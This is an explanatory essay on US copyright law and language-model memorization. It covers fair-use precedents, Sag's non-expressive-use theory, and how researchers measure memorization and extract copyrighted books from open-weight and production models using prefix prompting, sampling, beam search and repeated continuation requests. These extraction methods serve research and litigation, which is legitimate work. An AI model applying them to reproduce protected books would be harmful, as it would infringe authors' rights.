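# Does measurable memorization undercut the legal premise that AI training is non-expressive?

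## What do "copy", "expression" and "memorization" mean?

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on enormous amounts of text, much of it copyrighted. Authors, newspapers and music publishers have sued over this. *On Memorization*, a 2026 essay from the authors' nonprofit Authors Alliance, puts the number of US copyright suits against AI companies at roughly 100. One of the companies' main answers is that training is a non-expressive use, meaning that they copy works for a purpose that does not communicate the original expression to a human audience. But researchers have got some models to output long passages of their training text, and in a few cases nearly whole books. They call this ability memorization, and they can measure it. Does it contradict the premise that training is non-expressive? If it contradicts only part of the premise,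 which part, and for which models and works?

Some of the disagreement is about what words mean. In *The Files Are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), a computer scientist and a law professor, complain that parties, courts and scholars misunderstand one another because "memorization" is ambiguous. "Copy" causes similar confusion because its legal meaning is wider than its everyday one.

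### What copyright protects

Copyright protects a work's expression, meaning its particular words, images or sounds, but not its facts or ideas. The Ninth Circuit's *17.4 Copyright*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for the western states, gives the names and addresses in a telephone directory as an example of facts that nobody can own. Similarly, anyone may write a novel about a boarding school for young wizards, but they may not reprint J. K. Rowling's sentences. This distinction matters for AI because a model that took only facts, ideas and general patterns of language from a novel would take nothing that copyright protects.

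In American law, a "copy" is a physical thing. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 101*, a copy is a material object that holds a work in fixed form, whatever the technology, as long as someone can perceive, reproduce or communicate the work from it, with or without a machine. "Fixed" means stable enough to last for more than a transitory period. The work itself is abstract, and many objects can embody it. The House report that accompanies the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 102* treats a book as one kind of copy, alongside punch cards, microfilm and tape, rather than as a work. Congress chose broad wording to get away from older cases that had made protection depend on the medium, such as a 1908 Supreme Court decision about player-piano rolls.

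Cooper and Grimmelmann use the film *Barbie* to show how the definition applies to computers. A Blu-ray disc of *Barbie* is a copy of the film. So is a solid-state drive on which someone has saved the film, even at a lower resolution and in another file format, and the same drive can also be a copy of *Oppenheimer*. The test is whether a person can get enough of the work back out. Whether the inside of a language model meets this test is a disputed legal question.

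To prove infringement, the owner has to show that they own a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original elements of the work, so making a copy is not infringement by itself. Under the Ninth Circuit's *17.17 Copying*, the owner can prove copying by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. Without evidence of access, the similarity must be so striking that coincidence or a common source cannot explain it.

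The Ninth Circuit's *17.19 Substantial Similarity* sets out a two-step test for substantial similarity, not a percentage. The first step is an objective comparison of specific expressive elements, which the judge can decide. In the second, a jury decides whether an ordinary, reasonable audience would find the works alike in their total concept and feel. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Judges Criticize Ninth Circuit's Copyright Infringement Test in Concurring Opinions* (2026), two of the court's judges urged a more objective standard in early 2026, but the panel left the test in place. Length is a poor guide to the result. Cooper and Grimmelmann cite one court that found "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug enough to infringe the copyright in the film, and another that refused protection to the longer phrase "most personal sort of deodorant".

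A defendant who has copied protected expression can still plead fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying. Judges weigh four statutory factors, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Fair Use Index* explains roughly as follows:

1. Purpose and character of the use: courts favor noncommercial uses and "transformative" ones, which contribute something of their own, differ from the original in purpose or character, and do not take its place.
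2. Nature of the copyrighted work: copying a novel or a song is harder to defend than copying a news item or a technical article.
3. Amount and substantiality of the portion used: taking a large part usually counts against the user, though courts have excused the copying of whole works and condemned the taking of short passages that were the "heart" of a work.
4. Effect on the market: courts ask whether the use displaces sales of the original, and whether it would do substantial harm if it became widespread.

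No formula combines the four, and the Copyright Office warns that no fixed number of words, lines or pages is safe to take.

### How a language model writes

A language model continues text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The sentence "Once upon a time there was a king." would probably become nine tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. Software splits rarer words into several tokens, so a text usually has more tokens than words. By the usual rule of thumb, 50 tokens make about 37 English words, though Cooper and Grimmelmann quote a figure of only 25 words for one large training set.

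The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple computing units with connections of varying strength between them. The strengths are numbers called weights or parameters, and a large model has billions of them. Training sets their values. The model processes "Once upon a" and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, "time". It repeats this across the whole collection of text. At the end, training leaves only the adjusted weights, without saving the sentence in the model as a file.

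Generating text works the same way, but without the adjustment. The model produces only a list of probabilities. A separate sampling procedure picks one token from the list and adds it to the text, and the model then runs again on the longer text.

The text a model produces depends partly on how the procedure picks each token. Suppose that after "Once upon a" a model gives "time" a probability of 95 percent and "midnight" 2 percent (the figures are invented). Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it writes "time" on every run, and the same prompt always produces the same text. Random sampling draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so "midnight" will appear about once in fifty runs. Developers often limit which tokens can be drawn. For example, most of the experiments in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper,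 Lemley and colleagues, 2025) sample from only the 40 most probable tokens.

Memorized text may appear only after the model picks an unlikely word. "Once upon a midnight dreary" opens Edgar Allan Poe's poem *The Raven*, and a model that has picked "midnight" after "Once upon a" might well continue with the rest of the stanza. A researcher who ran that three-word prompt once, always taking the most likely next word, would see only a fairy tale.

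### What it means for a model to memorize

Under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, a model has memorized an item in its training data if someone can (1) use the model to reconstruct (2) an exact or near-exact copy (3) of at least a substantial portion (4) of that specific item.

To count as memorized, text must come from the model, not the person asking. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI by saying that any *Times* article can be read off the length of a toothpick, given a precise enough way to measure the length and translate it into text. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that all the information in Cowen's example is in the measuring instructions, which is why the toothpick yields any text equally well. Similarly, when a chatbot repeats a paragraph the user has just pasted in, the text comes from the user. In the *Times*'s examples, however, the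 model continued with text from the article that was not in the prompt.

The definition sets no threshold for "near-exact" and requires only that people consistently apply whichever threshold they choose. For example, when given just the name "Ann Graham Lotz", the image generator Stable Diffusion produced a grainier, slightly shifted version of one photograph from its training data, which counts as memorization. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 produced pictures of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford, which are not memorized because the films contain no such scene. The character is still recognizable, though, and its owner might have a copyright claim.

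"Once upon a time there was a king" does not satisfy the other two parts. It is too short to be a substantial portion of most texts, and so many stories begin this way that no specific text is its source. Several stanzas of *The Raven* would satisfy both parts.

"Memorization" here is a technical term, meaning that someone could rebuild a text from a set of numbers. The same test could be applied to a compressed file, and it implies no likeness to human memory, since it doesn't involve recollection, understanding or intent. Memorization is also only part of what a model learns. Cooper and Grimmelmann hold that all large generative models memorize some of their training data, but also that much of what they do is generalization from large amounts of it.

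Three neighboring words describe how memorized text comes out:

- Reconstruction is getting the text back from the model by any means, including methods nobody has invented yet.
- Regurgitation is the model's output of memorized text, whether or not the user wanted it.
- Extraction is regurgitation that the user set out to cause.

Regurgitation occurs when a model outputs memorized text that the user wasn't trying to obtain, as when a student asks a chatbot for something spooky and receives four stanzas of Poe. If a researcher enters the first stanza to test whether the model will produce the second, and it does, that is extraction. The *Times* complaint alleged regurgitation, setting passages of its reporting beside GPT-4 output that matched them for hundreds of words with only scattered differences. OpenAI answered that such prompting was "misuse" and not typical user activity, which amounts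 to calling it extraction. On Cooper and Grimmelmann's account, the text was already in the model's weights whichever label applies, because the output had no other source. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini makes the same point with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that output training text verbatim even when the prompt contained nothing meaningful.

A model can have memorized a text even if users never see it, because the company can refuse certain prompts or check answers against a database of protected works before showing them. Cooper and Grimmelmann offer Google Books as an imperfect analogy. Google stores complete scans but shows searchers only snippets, and the one page in ten that it permanently withholds is still in its database.

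The International Center for Law & Economics (2026), a think tank, reserves "memorization" for the observable reproduction of training text in outputs under specific prompting conditions, because it thinks disclosure is what law can most directly regulate. That definition may suit privacy law, its subject, but it is awkward for copyright. It makes it hard even to ask whether a model contains a text that its filters hide, a question that Cooper and Grimmelmann's usage allows.

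Even in their usage, memorization is not the same as infringement. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that the technical property is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement. A model might memorize and recite text that is not under copyright, such as an alphabetical list of the fifty states or Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse*, which Cooper and Grimmelmann give as an example of a work in the public domain. The Darth Vader pictures might infringe without any memorization.

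### Three things that may be copies

A novel can appear at three points in the development and use of a language model. In *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann analyze the copyright questions separately for each.

A developer makes the training copy when it downloads the novel and prepares it as data. This is an ordinary digital copy, usually of the whole text, and it exists whether or not the model later memorizes any of it. The model is a separate object produced by training. It could be a copy only of what it has memorized, which may be the whole novel, a few paragraphs or nothing. The output is the text that appears on a user's screen in response to a prompt, and it might reproduce a page of the novel.

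Different people may be responsible for each. One organization can assemble a dataset, another train a model on it, and a third run the chatbot. The fair use analysis can differ too. A developer may keep its training copies to itself, whereas the maker of an open-weight model lets anyone download the model, including whatever it has memorized. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues expect courts to judge an output separately from the model, and think a memorized passage in an output is less likely to be fair use. They say that finding a memorized book in a model bears on whether the model is a copy and on what it may output, but they leave to others the question of whether training on the book was fair use.

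## What does the claim that training is non-expressive say?

Training a model on a novel requires copying the novel. People who call training non-expressive seldom deny this, but they argue that nobody reads the copy. In *Non-Expressive Use*, the law professor Matthew Sag argues that such copying should generally be lawful, with examples such as search indexing, plagiarism detection and machine learning. Most of the support for the principle comes from four appeals court decisions between 1992 and 2015, none of them about generative AI.

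### The cases before generative AI

Around 1990 Accolade, an independent video game developer, wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console. A license would have made Sega the exclusive manufacturer of all Accolade's games, so Accolade did without one. It bought a console and three Sega game cartridges, and its engineers converted the machine code on the cartridges into readable printouts. They compared the printouts to find what the games had in common and wrote a manual describing what a game needs in order to run on the console. Accolade then wrote its own games from the manual. According to its employees, the only Sega code in those games was a startup sequence of 20 to 25 bytes, in programs of at least 500,000 bytes.

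In *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc* (1992), Judge Reinhardt, writing for the Ninth Circuit, held that Accolade's copying of Sega's programs was fair use. Accolade had a legitimate reason to study the parts of the programs that copyright does not protect, and it could not reach them without copying the rest. A contrary rule would have given Sega a monopoly over functional ideas that Congress had left free. But he rejected Accolade's argument that intermediate copies infringe only if the finished product resembles the original. The files and printouts were copies under the statute, and making them could infringe whatever the final games looked like.

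AI developers can cite Sega v. Accolade to show that copying an entire work is sometimes lawful as a way to reach unprotected material. But the precedent is limited. Judge Reinhardt left Sega free to sue over Accolade's finished games, and he gave computer programs less protection than traditional literary works because people cannot examine a program's unprotected parts without copying it. That reasoning does not apply to a novel, because anyone can find its facts and ideas by reading it.

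Turnitin, a plagiarism detection service, copied ordinary prose. Students at about 7,000 subscribing institutions submitted some 125,000 papers a day. The software compared each paper with earlier papers, journals and the internet, and estimated for the teacher what percentage was unoriginal. If the school wished, Turnitin also archived the whole paper for future comparisons. Four high school students sued over the archiving in *A.V. v. iParadigms*, arguing that storing an essay unaltered is not transformative.

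Judge Traxler (2009), writing for the Fourth Circuit, replied that a use can be transformative in function or purpose without changing the work. The company used the essays to detect copying, and its employees did not read them. The students pointed out that Turnitin missed some plagiarism, but Traxler held that a use need not achieve its purpose perfectly. The students also alleged that Turnitin might send a full copy of a student's paper to any client who asked. They had no evidence that this had happened to their own papers, so the court ruled only on the archiving.

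In *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust* (2014), the Second Circuit applied similar reasoning to a digital library of more than ten million works, which Google had scanned for universities. Members of the public could search for a word and see which pages of a book it appeared on and how often, but they could not see any of the book's text. The court called the searchable database "quintessentially transformative". It also refused to count lost license fees for search as market harm, because search results do not substitute for a book.

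HathiTrust also gave people with print disabilities, such as blindness, access to the full text of books. The Second Circuit said this was not transformative, because authors write books for people to read and these patrons were reading them, but it still held that the use was fair. So an AI developer that lost the argument about non-expressive use would not automatically lose on fair use, but it would need another justification.

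Google also kept scans of more than 20 million books, but its search engine did show people some of the text. A search for a word within a book returns up to three snippets, each usually an eighth of a page. In the Second Circuit's *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* (2015), Judge Leval reasoned that snippets help searchers decide whether they need the book. Someone looking for books on Einstein's theories can skip one that mentions "Einstein" 39 times if the snippets show that Einstein is the author's cat. Google also used the scans for a tool that charts how often words have appeared in print over the centuries. The court held that Google's copying was fair use, even though Google is a commercial company, because it gave the public information about books without providing a significant substitute for them.

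### Sag's theory

Sag (2009), in *Copyright and Copy-Reliant Technology*, had worked out a general argument before the two library cases reached the appeals court. He studied search engine caching, image-search thumbnails, Google's book scanning and Turnitin, all of which copy whole works automatically and in bulk as raw material for software. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A copyright owner's rights extend only as far as the communication of original expression to the public.
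2. Those rights protect authors against expressive substitution, which happens when people get an author's expression from someone else's copy.
3. Some technologies copy whole works without communicating their expression to the public, and such copying cannot substitute for that expression.
4. Therefore, such copying should generally not count as infringement.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise, which the statute does not state. Reinhardt read the Copyright Act literally in the Sega case, and on that reading it covers copies at every stage. Sag infers the premise from settled rules: copyright does not protect ideas, infringement depends on substantial similarity, and courts refuse to base infringement claims on unpublished drafts. He thinks these rules all suggest that copyright is concerned with what reaches an audience. In a shorter piece, *Some thoughts on Fair use, Transformative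 Use and Non-Expressive Use*, Sag puts the conclusion more strongly, saying that if communication and substitution are copyright's organizing principles, non-expressive uses must be fair.

In the 2009 article, Sag asked courts to apply the principle through fair use instead of creating a separate defense. A non-expressive use would count as highly transformative under the first factor. The amount taken would be insignificant under the third, and there would be no market harm under the fourth. Sag made an exception for software because people run programs instead of reading them. Without it, almost any use of a pirated program could count as non-expressive.

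He also argued on practical grounds that a search engine needs nearly complete coverage to be useful, and estimated that clearing the rights for Google's book collection would have cost between one and ten billion dollars before any royalties. He preferred to let owners opt out, and thought courts should count it in a defendant's favor if opting out was easy.

### Generative models and Sag's exceptions

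In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, Sag extended the argument to generative models. Search engines and Turnitin produce information about works, but a chatbot produces new writing, and at least one scholar thought that producing new writing was incompatible with non-expressive use. Sag disagreed, arguing that researchers may mine a digital library for patterns and then write about what they find. He saw no reason to treat a model differently, as long as its output does not convey the original expression of the works in its training data.

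Sag expected that a model usually would not reproduce the original expression in its training data, because training blends so many examples. The image generator Stable Diffusion trained on thousands of pictures of coffee cups. When asked for a coffee cup, it draws one with the features those pictures tend to share, and the result is not substantially similar to any of them. But Sag added that if the training data had included only one picture of a coffee cup, the model would in effect have stored a compressed version of it.

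Sag allowed for memorization from the start. He wrote that models are *mostly* not copies of their training data, and warned that more than a trivial amount of memorization would jeopardize the fair use defense. If ordinary and foreseeable uses of a model led to infringing output, the non-expressive rationale would no longer apply. He saw no obvious fair use rationale to replace it, except perhaps for noncommercial research.

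He thought such cases were probably rare. In one experiment he cited, computer scientists took the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data, generated 500 new images from the caption of each, and found only 109 near-copies.

Sag worried more about cartoon characters. He could not get Stable Diffusion or Midjourney, another image generator, to reproduce a particular painting by Salvador Dalí, but both readily drew Snoopy. He found no original that exactly matched any of the drawings. They probably infringed anyway, because copyright protects a distinctive character as well as individual drawings of it. A model trained on a thousand different pictures labeled "Snoopy" learns their common features, which make the character recognizable. As with the Darth Vader pictures from DALL·E 3, a test for copies of specific training images would miss these drawings.

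Sag recommended that developers remove duplicates from their training data, consider how large a model is relative to that data, and use filters where necessary. He suggested that courts might take such precautions into account when judging fair use.

### Three claims in one

Sag's two warnings concern different things. How much a model has memorized is a fact about the model, while infringing output in ordinary use is a fact about what people receive. The statement that training is non-expressive is ambiguous in a similar way, and people use it to make at least three claims:

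- The purpose claim is that developers copy works in order to learn general patterns.
- The content claim is that the trained model holds only statistics and no protected expression.
- The output claim is that users do not receive the protected expression.

These correspond roughly to the training copy, the model and the output. A developer can be right about one and wrong about another.

An author would have to show that the developer wanted the text itself to contradict the purpose claim. Good evidence would include internal messages about getting a model to recite popular novels, or a product feature designed to deliver song lyrics from the model's weights. Memorization of a novel is much weaker evidence, since the developer may have tried to prevent it. A model's failure to generalize from a particular book does not by itself change why the developer copied that book, just as Turnitin's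 failure to catch some plagiarism did not change what Turnitin was for. Memorization would be stronger evidence if the developer knew that its methods caused it, had an inexpensive way to reduce it, and chose not to.

Memorization bears most directly on the content claim. If someone can reconstruct several pages of a copyrighted novel from a model without supplying those pages, the model holds more than general statistics about language. Its weights are numbers, as are Google's charts of word frequency, but nobody could rebuild a book from those charts. One solid example refutes the claim that a model holds no protected expression, at least for that model. The developer can still argue that the model holds very little, or none from the plaintiff's book. To refute that, a plaintiff needs measurements of how much the model has memorized, and of which works.

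The output claim depends on what users receive. Substantial protected passages could contradict it if they appeared in records of real conversations or in tests with the kinds of prompts that ordinary people write. An extraction attack that needs thousands of attempts shows that the system *can* output the text, but is weak evidence of how often users receive it. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, filed in the OpenAI copyright litigation, Sag (2026) argues for judging transformativeness by outputs under realistic conditions.

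Filters can make the output claim true of a chatbot even when the underlying model has memorized a great deal. Filters offer much less protection with an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. The output claim can also be false when the model hasn't memorized any specific work, as the Snoopy pictures show.

### How far Google Books helps AI developers

In the Google case, something like the purpose and output claims held up, because Google copied books to provide information about them and showed users very little of the text. The content claim would plainly have been false, because Google's servers held every book in full. If fair use required a defendant to store no expression, Google would have lost. Developers can therefore argue that a model with some novels in its weights is no worse than a server with millions of complete books.

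But the judges excused the stored scans largely because Google kept people from reading them. For the snippets, the Second Circuit cared less about how much Google had copied than about how much it made available to people who might use it in place of the book. Repeating a search brought up the same snippets, and Google showed no more than one snippet per page for any search term. It permanently withheld about 22 percent of each book and turned snippets off for dictionaries, cookbooks and books of short poems, where a few lines might be all a reader wanted.

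The authors' lawyers tested these limits by employing researchers to run searches for weeks. The researchers never reached 16 percent of a book, and they collected mostly scattered fragments. The court remarked that even all the words of a book would be a poor substitute for it if they came in alphabetical order. It said that a coherent block of 16 percent "would raise a very different question".

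When a language model reproduces a long memorized passage, the words come out in their original order, so the court's reasoning about scattered fragments does not apply. The judges also observed that a book is cheap compared with the labor of collecting snippets, and that reasoning might apply. A novel that takes thousands of queries to extract is a poor substitute for a paperback, but a novel that comes out after a short prompt could be a good substitute.

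The plaintiffs also argued that hackers could steal Google's scans and put the books online. The Second Circuit accepted that unreasonably exposing authors to this risk could undermine a fair use defense, even if the defendant meant no harm. It rejected the argument on the evidence, because Google kept the scans on computers isolated from the public internet and the plaintiffs could not identify any thefts. HathiTrust had likewise shown that it kept its servers in locked racks and that only nine people had keys.

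The maker of an open-weight model can't say anything similar, since it gives the public whatever the model has memorized. The company that runs a production model can keep the weights on its own servers, but it invites the public to query them. If researchers can extract books through those queries, authors have evidence of exposure that the plaintiffs in the Google case lacked.

The purposes also differ. Google told people about the authors' books, whereas a chatbot writes text that may compete with them. Sega is the closer precedent, because Reinhardt distinguished between usurping the market for a work and entering the market with new works of the same type. But he also relied on the fact that copying was the only way to study the console's requirements. Google similarly had to copy entire books, because a search of partial copies could not reliably show whether a book contained a word.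 A developer may well need to copy an entire novel to train on it, but would still have to explain why the finished model needs to retain the novel's sentences.

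## How is memorization measured?

Nobody knows how to read text directly from a model's weights, so researchers mostly test for memorization by giving the model part of a text and measuring how well it produces the rest. Their methods differ in what counts as success, and two of them can give results that differ by a factor of four for the same model and passages.

### Discoverable extraction

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, helped to establish the standard test, which researchers call discoverable extraction. It usually works like this:

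1. Take a passage of 100 tokens from the training data.
2. Give the model the first 50 tokens (the prefix) as a prompt.
3. Let the model write 50 more tokens under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token.
4. Count a success only if the output matches the real continuation (the suffix) exactly.

The tester repeats this for thousands of passages and reports the success rate. The test takes little compute because it needs only one run per passage, and developers often include the result in technical reports for new models. The lengths are conventions. Carlini and his coauthors also tried prefixes of up to 500 tokens, and the developers of Pythia, a family of open-weight research models, used 32 tokens for each half. Longer prefixes tend to bring out more memorized text, so rates from tests with prefixes of different lengths aren't comparable.

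Greedy decoding makes the test repeatable, but it can miss memorized text. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example from Pythia 12B. After the prefix, the model's first choice was the correct token 36 times in a row. At the next step the correct token came second, so greedy decoding chose the wrong one and the rest of the output diverged from the passage. With that one token corrected, the model would have completed the suffix, because the correct token was its first choice at every remaining step. Hayes and colleagues calculated that random sampling would produce the whole suffix 16.2 percent of the time, but discoverable extraction counts the passage as a failure.

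The test can also exaggerate what users see, because most chatbots don't use greedy decoding. Pythia 2.8B had a greedy extraction rate of 1.3 percent on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron that were in its training data. With random sampling, it took more than 17 tries per email before 1.3 percent of the emails had at least a 50 percent chance of appearing. Greedy decoding can also rank models incorrectly. It extracted more of the emails from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar model, but random sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo at every number of tries.

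### Extraction probability

Hayes and colleagues proposed measuring how likely the model is to produce the suffix, instead of whether it does so on one run. If the suffix has 50 tokens, its extraction probability is

p = P(token 1 | prefix) × P(token 2 | prefix and token 1) × … × P(token 50 | prefix and tokens 1 to 49)

where the bar means "given". For a suffix of only three tokens with probabilities of 90, 80 and 95 percent, p would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 68 percent.

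A tester can compute p in a single pass through the model, without generating any text. The tester feeds in the real passage, prefix and suffix together, and records the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. To check this method, Hayes and colleagues generated 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies matched the calculated probabilities.

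The result depends on the sampling method as well as the model. A common setting samples only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, so a suffix has zero probability if any of its tokens falls outside that set.

The probability of a 50-token suffix is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is usually tiny. Even if each token has a probability of 90 percent, the probability of the whole suffix is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. In their 2025 study of books, Cooper and colleagues counted a suffix as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 percent. To reach that threshold, the token probabilities need a geometric mean of about 87 percent. If three tokens had probabilities of 10 percent each, the other 47 would have to be certain.

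An attacker can try more than once. If each try succeeds with probability p, all n tries fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At p = 0.1 percent, an attacker succeeds once in 1,000 tries on average. But 1,000 tries give only a 63 percent chance of at least one success, because some batches of 1,000 contain more than one success and others contain none. A 95 percent chance takes about 3,000 tries. The table shows the same calculations for other values of p, assuming that every token in a 50-token suffix has the same probability.

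| Probability per token | Probability of the suffix | Average tries per success | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60.5% | 1.7 | 4 |
| 95% | 7.7% | 13 | 38 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 194 | 580 |
| 87.1% | 0.1% | 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 50% | 0.00000000000009% | about 1 quadrillion | about 3 quadrillion |

Hayes and colleagues call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if the probability of producing its suffix at least once in n tries is p or more. They recommend no values for n and p, because the acceptable risk depends on the text. Someone trying to extract a credit card number can check each guess elsewhere, so one success in a thousand may be enough. Someone trying to extract a novel has no such check and can't tell which of a thousand continuations is the real one.

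The same arithmetic works for models that don't generate text from left to right. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to diffusion models, which fill in the tokens of a passage over several steps, by multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens, each taken at the step where the model fills it in.

A model can also give a suffix a probability that is far above chance but too low for an attacker to exploit. At a probability of 10⁻²¹, an attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ tries for a 95 percent chance of success. At a thousand tries a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore reserves the term "extractable memorization" for text that meets two conditions. Its probability must be too high to explain by the general predictability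 of language, and a realistic number of queries must be nearly certain to produce it. The paper reports that Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but that only 12.3 percent of the book can be extracted word for word within 100,000 queries per passage.

### Allowing small differences

An exact-match test does not count a passage as memorized if the model's output differs by even a comma. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes a passage of *The Great Gatsby* whose probability of exact extraction from Llama 2 70B was below the 0.1 percent threshold. Allowing a space after a dash raised the probability to 77.7 percent.

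Near-verbatim extraction allows up to five edits in a 50-token suffix. Levenshtein distance counts these edits as the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The near-verbatim extraction probability is the sum of the probabilities of every continuation within that limit. For another *Gatsby* passage, Llama 1 13B produced the exact suffix 14.3 percent of the time. Adding the probabilities of just two near-matches raised the total to 35.8 percent.

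But there are too many near-matches to check individually. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to replace up to two tokens in a 50-token suffix, and vastly more ways to make up to five edits that can include insertions and deletions. One can instead generate many continuations and count how many fall within the limit, but reliably estimating a probability of around 0.1 percent takes about 100,000 continuations per passage.

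The 2026 method instead uses beam search, which follows several probable continuations at once. At each step, the program extends each of the 20 most probable continuations so far with its 40 most probable next tokens, then keeps the 20 most probable of the resulting 800 candidates. After the fiftieth token, it keeps all 800 and adds up the probabilities of those within five edits of the real suffix. The sum is a lower bound, since any near-match the search missed could only increase it.

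The search works because memorized text consists mostly of the tokens the model ranks as most probable. Any other token has a probability of at most 50 percent, so ten of them would push a continuation below the 0.1 percent threshold. A 50-token continuation above the threshold therefore contains at most nine, and a search that follows the most probable continuations has a good chance of finding it. For one *Gatsby* passage, the lower bound was 89 percent of an estimate from 10,000 samples and took about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

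Cooper, Lemley and their coauthors compared four ways of measuring memorization on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model with published training data. Greedy decoding with exact matching extracted 0.61 percent of the passages, and allowing five edits raised this to 1.62 percent. Counting passages whose extraction probability met the 0.1 percent threshold gave 1.42 percent for exact matches and at least 2.57 percent with five edits. A claim that a model memorized "under 1 percent" of a dataset is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method the researchers used.

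Beam search can also extract text. Cooper and colleagues note in the books study that it can often recover a near-exact suffix in one attempt, even where random sampling would need around a thousand. The extraction probability therefore describes the risk under a particular sampling method, and somebody who can run the model themselves may need far fewer attempts. An allowance of five edits in 50 tokens mostly covers spelling, punctuation and small changes of wording. A close paraphrase would fail the test, even if a court might find it substantially similar.

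### How much of a book?

An extraction rate averaged over random passages is of little use to the author of a particular book. About 0.6 percent of random passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, are extractable from Llama 3.1 70B. The same average could come from a model that had memorized a page or two of every book, or from one that had memorized a small number of books completely and nothing else.

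In the books study, Cooper and colleagues test one book at a time with a sliding window. They take 100 tokens from the start of the book, compute the extraction probability of the second 50 given the first 50, move ten characters forward, and repeat until the end. *The Great Gatsby*, at 270,870 characters, gives roughly 27,000 overlapping passages. The overlap is useful because outsiders usually don't know where the developer split the text for training, and a passage that starts in one place can be easier to extract than one that starts a few words later.

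They then compute coverage:

coverage = (characters inside at least one extractable suffix) ÷ (characters in the book)

Each character counts once, even if several suffixes contain it. If a 1,000-character text had two extractable suffixes, one covering characters 101 to 300 and the other 251 to 450, its coverage would be 35 percent, not 40.

Coverage depends on how probable a suffix must be to count as extractable. For Llama 3.1 70B and the first Harry Potter book, coverage is 91 percent when the minimum probability is 1 percent and 43 percent when it is 50 percent. Coverage also depends on prefix length. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, lengthening the prefix from 50 to 800 tokens raised coverage from about 12.5 percent to nearly 80 percent.

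Coverage measures how much of a book the model can reproduce in pieces. High coverage doesn't mean that a user could get the whole book from the model, because the tester supplies the 50 tokens of real text that come before each suffix. Anyone using this method to copy a novel would already need to have at least half of it.

Testers of production models usually see only the output text, because providers don't normally reveal token probabilities. Chatbots also tend to reply to a prefix instead of continuing it. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked chatbots to continue the opening words of a book, kept asking for more, and compared the accumulated output with the original.

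Their program finds runs of identical words that occur in the same order in both texts. It joins runs separated by no more than two words and discards anything shorter than 20 words. It then joins what remains across gaps of up to ten words and keeps only blocks with at least 100 matching words. Near-verbatim recall is the number of matching words in those blocks divided by the number of words in the book.

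The count is conservative because it excludes words in the gaps and may miss passages that come out in the wrong order. A high score is good evidence of memorization, but a low score could mean that the model memorized nothing or that the chatbot refused to go on. Cooper and Grimmelmann add that a provider's limits on long or repeated prompts might reduce how much text comes out.

### Training with and without the text

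All of these tests compare the model's output with a text. None of them shows directly that training on the text caused the match. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, tested for this by training models with and without each document. Their definition is

mem(x) = (average score on x of models trained with x) − (average score on x of models trained without x)

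The score is per-token accuracy, which is how often the model's top prediction for the next token is correct, given the real text up to that point. If models trained on an article predicted 80 percent of its tokens correctly and models not trained on it predicted 45 percent correctly, the article's counterfactual memorization would be the difference, 0.35.

For each dataset, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Any given document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300, so they could use the same 400 models to score every document. Training two separate sets of models for each document would have been impractical.

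Unusual texts scored highest. A news item in capital letters about a report from the American Jewish Congress scored 0.65. A formulaic article about stock options scored under 0.04. The dataset contained many near-copies of it with different company names, so a model trained without the article could still learn its wording from the others.

Zhang and colleagues wanted that result because they were trying to separate rare memorized details from common phrases, but it can be misleading for copyright. Suppose a hundred websites reproduce the same chapter of a novel. A model might recite the chapter perfectly, yet each copy would have a counterfactual score near zero, because removing that copy alone would change almost nothing. Testing whether the model depended on the chapter would require removing every copy.

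The method also needs the training data and hundreds of training runs. Zhang's models had about 112 million parameters, and repeating the experiment with a model hundreds of times larger would be prohibitively expensive. Even then, the score would be an average over many similarly trained models, so it wouldn't measure what one released model contains.

### Memorization in bits

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) argues that extraction tests don't prove memorization, because a model can output a text it hasn't memorized. For example, a model that can do arithmetic may correctly complete "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" without having seen the answer. The paper aims to measure how much information a model has about a specific text beyond what it could know from general patterns.

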